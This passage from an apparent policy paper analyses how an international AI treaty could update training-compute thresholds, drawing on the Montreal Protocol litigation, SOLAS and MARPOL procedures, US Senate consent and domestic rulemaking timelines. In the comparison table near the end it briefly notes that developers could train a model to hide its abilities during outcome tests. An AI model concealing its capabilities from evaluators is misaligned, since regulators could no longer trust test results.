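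The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tonnes and let other users draw on the stocks too. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the agency to follow the protocol and therefore the decisions of its parties.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol "are not 'law'" and that American courts can't enforce them. The judges found nothing in the protocol suggesting that such decisions would bind domestic courts. Other parties had known about the American rule and had not used the protocol's procedure for non-compliance. The judges compared the case to a fuel-saving treaty whose members later agree at a meeting on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody, they reasoned, would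 think that agreement had changed American law.

The ruling is narrower than it first appears, because both sides agreed that the decisions were not "adjustments". The Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol includes adjustments, along with amendments that have entered into force. Judge Edwards wrote separately to stress how limited the holding was. Legal scholars disagreed about its reach. Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006), a blog post by a scholar whose work the court cited, interpreted the ruling as a rejection of lawmaking by treaty bodies. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), posted five days later, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments.

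The difference between a decision and an adjustment would be important for an AI treaty. If the treaty only provided that its members would agree on a compute threshold each year, an American court would probably treat the threshold like the methyl bromide decisions. A court would be more likely to enforce the threshold if it were in an annex with a formal amendment procedure and Congress had passed a law that followed the annex.

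A national law that incorporates treaty amendments would need careful wording if the treaty allowed opt-outs. The Clean Air Act's definition of the Montreal Protocol includes amendments "that have entered into force" but does not add "for the United States". An AI law with the same phrase could be read to include an amendment that the government had formally rejected.

### Whether silence can replace the Senate's consent

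Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president makes treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Under an opt-out procedure, the president can accept an amendment by doing nothing, so it is unclear whether the Senate must approve each one.

The main argument against a new vote is that the Senate consents in advance when it approves a treaty that contains an opt-out amendment procedure. Amendments to the SOLAS annex have long bound the United States without separate votes, which supports this view. The argument is strongest for changes that senators could have foreseen, such as a new standard for lifeboats.

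Critics reply that advance consent must have limits, because otherwise one vote could permanently give the treaty power to a foreign majority. The D.C. Circuit raised this concern in the methyl bromide case, warning that if the treaty parties' decisions were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. The judges chose a reading that avoided the question, so they did not rule on it.

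On a third view, an amendment accepted by silence would bind the United States towards other countries but would change nothing for companies until Congress, or an agency authorized by Congress, acted. This view fits both the methyl bromide case and *Medellín*. It also makes the Senate's role less urgent, since elected lawmakers still control what happens at home. However, the president could still create international obligations that the country then breaks.

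Letting a domestic agency set the threshold carries less legal risk than letting a treaty body set it. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal law for delegating too much power in 1935, and in June 2025 it again upheld a broad delegation to an agency. A legally safer design for an AI treaty would therefore have the US regulator set the threshold by rule, using the annex as a reference point.

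The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it accepted the simplified procedure but required the president to notify its foreign relations committee within ten days of learning that a party had proposed adding a chemical. The president must also report on the likely effects, including on American industry.

### What changes at home when a threshold moves

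Lowering a compute threshold takes more than editing a number. The table assumes that a national law already covers models above the old threshold.

| Area | What a lower threshold requires | Can a regulator with existing authority do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | More developers and data centres must declare training runs | Yes, by issuing a rule |
| Licences | Officials must review runs that previously needed no permission | Yes, if the law already has a licensing system |
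| Agency powers | Inspectors need access to smaller sites, and the agency needs more staff | Partly, since new powers and money usually need a vote |
| Company procedures | Developers must count compute across more projects, allow time for approval and change contracts with cloud providers | The companies do this, using whatever notice they get |

Existing AI laws give regulators different amounts of authority to change compute thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the statute, and a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

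The Novichok cases give a rough idea of how long a regulator needs. The Australian regulations came just over six months after adoption in November 2019, and the American ones just over 13 months after. The process can take longer when new legislation is needed. In the United States, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued the declaration rules in December 1999, 32 months after the Senate's approval.

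The next table uses these figures to estimate how long after adoption a new threshold would bind companies. It assumes that national work starts on the day of adoption and runs alongside the treaty's own delay, so the total is the longer of the two.

| Treaty's own delay | Law follows the annex automatically | Regulator issues a rule | Legislature passes a law, then the regulator issues a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
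| 1 month (provisional application) | 1 month | 6 to 13 months | 32 months |
| 12 months (current health regulations) | 12 months | 12 to 13 months | 32 months |
| 18 months (SOLAS minimum) | 18 months | 18 months | 32 months |

Shortening the treaty's delay from 18 months to one month saves 17 months if national law updates automatically and 5 to 12 months if a regulator has to issue a rule. It saves nothing if each change needs a new law. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, after 32 months a developer could match a model at the new threshold with about a nineteenth of the compute.

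Thirty-two months is probably too long an estimate for changing a single number, because Congress was building a whole system in the 1990s. Legislatures can also act within weeks in a crisis. The regulator estimates, however, hold only if officials start early, and officials may prefer to wait until they know whether the amendment will survive the objection window. Under SOLAS, the window closes six months before entry into force, so a regulator that waited would finish 18 to 25 months after adoption. The British backlog shows that an agency with the authority to act can still be slow. An agency can also lose its authority, as happened when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

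### The democratic objection to automatic updating

Automatic updating is the fastest option and the hardest to defend democratically. Legislators approve a law without knowing what it will later require, and a meeting of foreign governments can change duties that carry fines or prison sentences at home. For AI, lowering a threshold could bring companies under regulation for the first time.

Supporters reply that a country still has a say because its government takes part in the meeting and can object during the window, but its parliament has less influence. Ministers promised the British Parliament a statement on automatic changes, and the one in December 2025 came 16 days before most of them took effect. SOLAS amendments that enter into force on 1 January must have passed their objection deadline by the previous 1 July, so by the time Parliament received the statement, Britain could no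 longer reject those amendments under the ordinary procedure. Notice at the start of the window would let members press ministers to object, though a short window might still leave too little time for a vote, as some governments found with the ten-month health window.

Legislatures can also limit which changes take effect automatically. After the 1997 decision on methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow the protocol's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to go no further. That freeze protected farmers from stricter international deadlines, but a similar one would defeat the purpose of a compute threshold that has to keep falling. A range would work better. For example, the law could let the threshold follow the annex down to a tenth of its original value and require a vote to go lower. If efficiency tripled each year, legislators would have to vote again after about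 two years.

Another safeguard is a parliamentary veto, as in the EU's procedure for its own threshold. This takes three to six months, which could overlap with the treaty's objection window. A legislature could also let reporting duties update automatically while requiring a vote to extend bans or criminal penalties.

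## Rules that need fewer amendments

Even when a national law updates automatically with a treaty annex, states must first amend the annex. They can avoid much of that delay by writing future changes into the treaty from the start. They can agree on a schedule for tightening limits, tie a limit to a measure that changes over time, specify an outcome and leave the tests to a technical body, or set limits that expire unless renewed.

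### Tightening steps agreed in advance

MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, has used a schedule since 2013. New ships of 400 gross tonnage or more, if they are of the types covered, must meet an Energy Efficiency Design Index, which is roughly the carbon dioxide a ship emits by design for each tonne it carries one nautical mile. The index may not exceed

(1 − X/100) × reference line

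The reference line reflects earlier ships of the same type and size, and X is the required percentage cut. For most ship types, X was 10 from 2015, 20 from 2020 and 30 from 2025. Governments adopted the whole schedule in 2011, so one amendment tightened the limit three times. The Croatian Register of Shipping describes a similar formula for ships already in service.

Some ships improved faster than the schedule required. In a 2016 review required by the treaty, the IMO's environment committee looked at data suggesting that several ship types, especially container ships, already met or beat the 2020 standard. It left that standard unchanged, according to *No tightening yet of mandatory energy efficiency standards*, an article from the ship-fuel trade association IBIA. In 2020 the committee brought the last step forward from 2025 to April 2022 for some types, including general cargo ships and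 LNG carriers, according to the law firm Thommessen. That change required a formal amendment and took effect more than five years after the review.

Ship designs improve by tens of percent in a decade, so the error was modest. AI algorithms may improve several-fold in a year.

### A compute threshold that falls by formula

Suppose a treaty starts with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and divides it by three each year, because states expect algorithms to become three times more efficient annually. After n years the threshold is

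10^24 / 3^n

The table compares this with the threshold that would keep the original coverage if the actual rate were twice or half the expected rate.

| Years after the start | Formula | Needed if the real rate is 6x | Needed if the real rate is 1.5x | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | None |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 2x |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 4x |
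| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 8x |

The error doubles every year. If the real rate is 6x, after three years a developer can stay under the threshold and still train a model that would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, eight times the original limit. If the real rate is 1.5x, after three years the threshold covers models an eighth as demanding as states intended, and small developers face duties that states did not intend for them.

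The error could be much larger than a factor of two. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from 3x to 60x. If states wrote 3x into the formula and the true gain were 60x, the threshold would be 8,000 times too high after three years.

States could limit the error by replacing each assumed rate with a measured one. If measuring takes a year, the threshold after two years uses the measured rate for the first year and the assumed 3x for the second. If the real rate is 6x, the thresholds after one, two and three years are 3.3 × 10^23, 5.6 × 10^22 and 9.3 × 10^21, each only twice what it should be.

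But the rate is hard to measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call gathering evidence by experiment "prohibitively expensive" and ask whether regulators could fund such tests themselves. The best algorithms are also trade secrets, so a measurement based on published models would probably be too low. A state that wanted the threshold to fall slowly could encourage its companies to publish less.

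Even the right formula would require changes elsewhere in the treaty. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could reach the third-year threshold of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in 27 days, so the limit on unmonitored chips would need its own schedule.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly. This would handle surprises better, but only if regulators use the power.

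### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

A threshold can also be a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how a regulator could apply one. At the start of each quarter, the regulator would identify the existing model trained with the most compute. The rule would cover any model trained that quarter with at least a tenth as much.

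They forecast how many models would exceed fixed and relative thresholds by 2028. They projected that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023 and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The relative threshold catches a median of 14 to 16 models a year, with intervals that span 6 to 35. The first two figures are running totals and the last counts only one year's new models, so subtracting each year's median total from the next gives a fairer comparison.

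| New models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 142 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 | 81 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 60 |

The relative threshold keeps regulators' workload steady, while the fixed ones roughly double it or more. The model reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its intervals, but those intervals were wide, and Kumar and Manning built the model on data from the same years. They also warn that their database omits many smaller models, so the medians are probably too low.

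Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar results with a different method. It projected about 30 models (range 10 to 80) above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

There is still too little evidence to test either forecast. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on a list whose newest entries date from about mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. Kumar and Manning expected 32 to 64 by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. But Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026*, found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024 and increasingly withheld details of the most capable ones.

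The largest known run has also almost stopped growing. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest. A threshold at a tenth of the largest known run would therefore have stayed near 5 × 10^25 for 19 months. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, as it had before, the threshold would have reached about 6 × 10^26. Developers may be training smaller models or just disclosing less, and a relative threshold can't distinguish the two. Size is also a weaker guide to ability than it was. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals.

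If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, one company can move it for everyone. Epoch AI's list has compute estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and a tenth of Grok-3's compute covers six of them. Without Grok-3, the largest run would be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, and a tenth of that would cover 18 of the remaining 24. Grok-3 alone therefore removes 13 other models from the rule. Basing the threshold on the fifth-largest run would help, because on this list that run is 5 × 10^25 with or without Grok-3. Epoch AI already defines "frontier" models similarly, as those in the top five by training compute when released.

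The more basic objection is that a relative threshold normally rises, whereas efficiency gains call for a lower one. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times more efficient, then after one year the strongest model below the threshold is as capable as one that would have taken 15 times the original threshold to train at the start. A rising threshold suits a rule meant to keep regulators informed about the newest models, and Erben and colleagues recommend thresholds for that purpose, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It doesn't suit a ban. A relative threshold would also stop working under a treaty that capped training runs, because the largest lawful run would be the cap.

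The EU uses a fixed threshold for "systemic" AI models, which officials can change. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Erben and colleagues recommended setting it at 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change. With a relative threshold, the Commission would not have had to decide whether to change the number.

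### Outcomes in the treaty, tests in guidelines

States can put the result they want in the treaty and let a technical body choose how to measure it. For example, MARPOL itself sets the limit on a ship's design index, while guidelines set out how to calculate the index. The IMO's environment committee can change the guidelines by resolution, without an objection window. It did so in 2021, when it added a section on reporting index values (IMO's *Amendments to the 2018 Guidelines on the Method of Calculation*).

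The IMO went further with the carbon intensity of ships in service. Its guidelines contain the reference lines and yearly reduction factors as well as the calculation method (Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore circular, 2021). In April 2025 the committee amended the guidelines to set the factors through 2030 (Lloyd's Register, *Summary Report MEPC 83*, 2025). The committee can therefore decide how strict the rule is without amending the treaty, which is faster but removes states' chance to object.

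An AI treaty might forbid releasing any model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and have a technical body publish the tests. The rule would cover a dangerous model no matter how little compute was used to train it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a compromise between what policymakers worry about and what they can measure. This rule is closer to what they worry about, but compliance is somewhat harder to measure.

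This approach also depends on the tests being ready, and the EU's standards were late. The Commission first proposed that duties for high-risk systems should begin some months after the standards were available, and no later than fixed dates. Lawmakers kept only the fixed dates, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. A start date linked to the standards would not need amending if the standards were late again, but it would let slow drafters postpone the law.

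### Limits that expire unless renewed

An expiry date forces states to look at a limit again. What happens when they disagree depends on the default.

If a limit disappears when it isn't renewed, a state that wants no limit needs only to wait. The New START treaty, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, allowed a single five-year extension and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Suppose an AI threshold needs yearly renewal by the United States and China, and each is 70% likely to agree each time, independently of the other and of earlier years. The threshold then has about a 12% chance of surviving three renewals.

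The treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically, for example to a third of its current value, unless states agree to keep it. A government that preferred the current threshold would then have to persuade the others. This would shift bargaining power to states that want stricter limits, so a leading state might refuse to join on those terms.

Expiry works better for test methods, which go out of date within about a year. A test that every new model passes could drop out of the annex automatically. The technical body would need to have a replacement ready, or developers would be required to test without having a test to use.

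### How the methods compare

| Method | What inspectors must check | How someone could manipulate it | What developers know in advance | Gains from computing after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule or formula | The compute used in each run | Start runs before a step, or leave compute out of the count | Every threshold, unless measurements correct it | Missed |
| Fraction of the largest run | Every large run, including the largest | Train or announce an oversized run, or hide one | The current period's threshold | Missed |
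| Outcome duty | How a model behaves under agreed conditions | Train a model to hide abilities, or lobby for easy tests | The goal, but not next year's test | Caught if tests allow enough computing |
| Expiring limit | The same as for the limit itself | Refuse to renew, or demand concessions | The rule until its expiry date | Missed until states discuss renewal |

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal that borrows from international bank rules, argues that fixed thresholds encourage companies to plan around them and that moving thresholds are harder to time releases against. But moving thresholds also make planning harder for honest developers. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before their final large training run begins that they will exceed a threshold, though they commit money and chips earlier. A treaty could reduce the problem by applying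 the threshold in force on the day a developer declares the run. The EU protects developers in another way, by letting those above the threshold try to show that their model does not pose a systemic risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

Relative thresholds are the hardest to verify, because inspectors must know the size of the largest training run before they can apply the rule to any other. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the method doesn't work for "reasoning" models, which do extra computing before they answer. Inspectors with access to data centres should get more accurate figures.

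None of the compute formulas would catch gains that developers make after the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such gains from extra computing while a model answers, from training a small model on a larger one's outputs, and from fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would therefore use under 10^22, below even the third-year threshold of 3.7 × 10^22. The treaty would miss this work unless it also counted the original training.

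Outcome tests can miss these gains too. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A test with one attempt would nearly always pass it as safe, but someone who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The annex would have to state how much computing testers may use, and that limit would go out of date as computing became cheaper.

### Decisions that states would still have to make

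States would need to decide on any change in what the treaty measures. Counting the computing done after training, for example, would bring in companies that run models but never train them. That is more like adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol, which requires ratification, than adjusting an existing limit. Such changes may come often. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, and they expect new training methods to keep making cumulative compute harder to define.

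They would also have to decide what to do when a formula fails. A treaty could set an expected range, such as an efficiency gain between 1.5x and 6x a year, and require a meeting within 60 days if measurements fell outside it. The last threshold would stay in force until states agreed on a new formula. Raising a threshold loosens the rules, so it should also need a vote, just as emergency powers should only tighten them.

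Before writing a formula, states must agree on the threshold's purpose, which determines whether the number should fall or rise, and on which way to err. If they write a yearly rate of 6x into the formula and the real rate is 3x, the threshold will be eight times too low after three years, and many developers of weaker models will have to file reports. The reverse error would make it eight times too high, and some dangerous models would go unreported. For a reporting duty, a threshold that is too low mostly adds paperwork, so the faster rate is the safer choice. A ban with too low a threshold could stop useful research, and governments would probably disagree about how much of that to accept.
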